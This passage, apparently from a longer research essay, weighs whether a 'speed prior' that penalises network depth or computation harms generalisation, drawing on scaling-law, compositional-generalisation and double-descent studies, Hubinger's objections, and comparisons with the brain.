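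The number of facts a network can hold depends mainly on how many weights it has, while its ability to combine those facts depends more on how many steps it can take. This suggests that a brain would recognize and recall things well at a glance, but reason well only when it has time for repeated processing. People roughly fit this pattern, but so would any learner with many weights and limited time.

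Another way to test the effect of depth is to make a network shallower and wider while keeping the number of weights fixed. Jared Kaplan and colleagues did this with language models in *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* (2020) and found that shape hardly affected prediction error. A model with 6 very wide layers came within 3% of the error of one with 48 narrower layers.

That error is an average over all kinds of text, much of which needs little reasoning. *The Impact of Depth on Compositional Generalization in Transformer Language Models* (Jackson Petty and colleagues, 2023) tested whether depth helps models handle new combinations of familiar parts. It compared models of three sizes, trading width for depth within each size. Deeper models did better, even after accounting for their advantage in predicting text generally, but most of the benefit came from the first few extra layers.

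Of these experiments, this one bears most directly on how a speed prior affects generalisation. A tight limit on depth made networks worse at extending what they had learned to new combinations, as Hubinger feared, but a moderate limit did little harm. It is uncertain how tight a limit the brain's 15 or so stages per glance represent, because a stage of neurons and a layer of a language model do different amounts of computation.

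### Double descent

Hubinger raised a separate objection to speed priors in *Musings on the Speed Prior*. As a network gets larger, its performance on new data often improves, then gets worse, then improves again, a pattern called double descent. Performance is worst at about the size where the network can only just fit all its training data. Larger networks take more computation to run, so choosing the fastest network that fits the data means choosing the smallest, which is about the size that performs worst.

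A commenter replied that these experiments mostly change a network's width, which adds arithmetic to each layer but doesn't add layers, so the network's speed hardly changes. Hubinger answered his own objection similarly, saying that someone who measures speed by depth can penalise depth heavily because language models perform about equally well over a wide range of shapes. He accepted that this gives up the speed priors that count total computation.

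The reply about width is correct for the best-known experiments. In *Deep Double Descent* (2019), Preetum Nakkiran and colleagues mainly widened their networks, and the rise in test error was largest when some of the training labels were wrong. A year later, in *Optimal Regularization Can Mitigate Double Descent*, Nakkiran and others showed that a well-chosen penalty on the size of the weights can remove this rise. The objection therefore applies to a learner that picks the smallest network able to fit every example, including the mislabeled ones, but a learner that balances size against errors can avoid the problem.

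In a 2020 study, Eshaan Nichani, Adityanarayanan Radhakrishnan and Caroline Uhler added layers to convolutional image-recognition networks that were already large enough to fit their training data. Errors on new images fell at first and then rose, so a penalty that kept these networks from going beyond the best depth would have helped.

Extra width requires more neurons and energy from a brain but little extra time, so double descent is weak evidence against a preference for few steps. A brain may also be well past the peak in test error, which occurs when a network has barely enough parameters to fit its training data. With 100 trillion synapses and a billion seconds of life, a brain has 100,000 synapses per second of experience. That is plenty if it has to fit only what people go on to remember, at about 2 bits a second. If it learns by predicting all its sensory input, which Cannell put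 at a million bits a second, it has fewer synapses than bits to fit, and the comparison is inconclusive.

### Costs during training and costs at run time

In the wiring and energy experiments, the penalty is part of what training minimises, so it affects every weight update. It acts as a prior by pushing the network away from solutions that use more wiring or energy, even when they fit the data equally well.

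Most hardware constraints don't shape what a network learns in this way. Each layer of a language model takes time and energy to run, but this has no effect on the weights. A network trained on a fast chip computes exactly the same function when it is moved to a chip that is a thousand times slower. Penalising long answers during training taught one of the reasoning models described earlier to reason more briefly. Cutting off its answers at a certain length when it runs would also save time, but it wouldn't change what the model had learned.

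The experiments with tables and loops fit neither case. The researchers changed which operations were available, and training then favored whichever ones reduced errors, with no reward for using fewer steps. These experiments therefore test the effect of limiting resources rather than penalizing their use.

Brains may have costs of all these kinds. Wiring and energy probably affect learning directly, since a brain has to build and maintain the synapses that store what it learns, and it can't keep many neurons active while it learns. Slow neurons affect learning, and so would act as a prior, only when a late answer counts as a failure. A child who works out where a ball will land only after it has landed misses the catch, so the method that produced the answer isn't reinforced, but a sum done slowly at home can earn the same praise as one done quickly.
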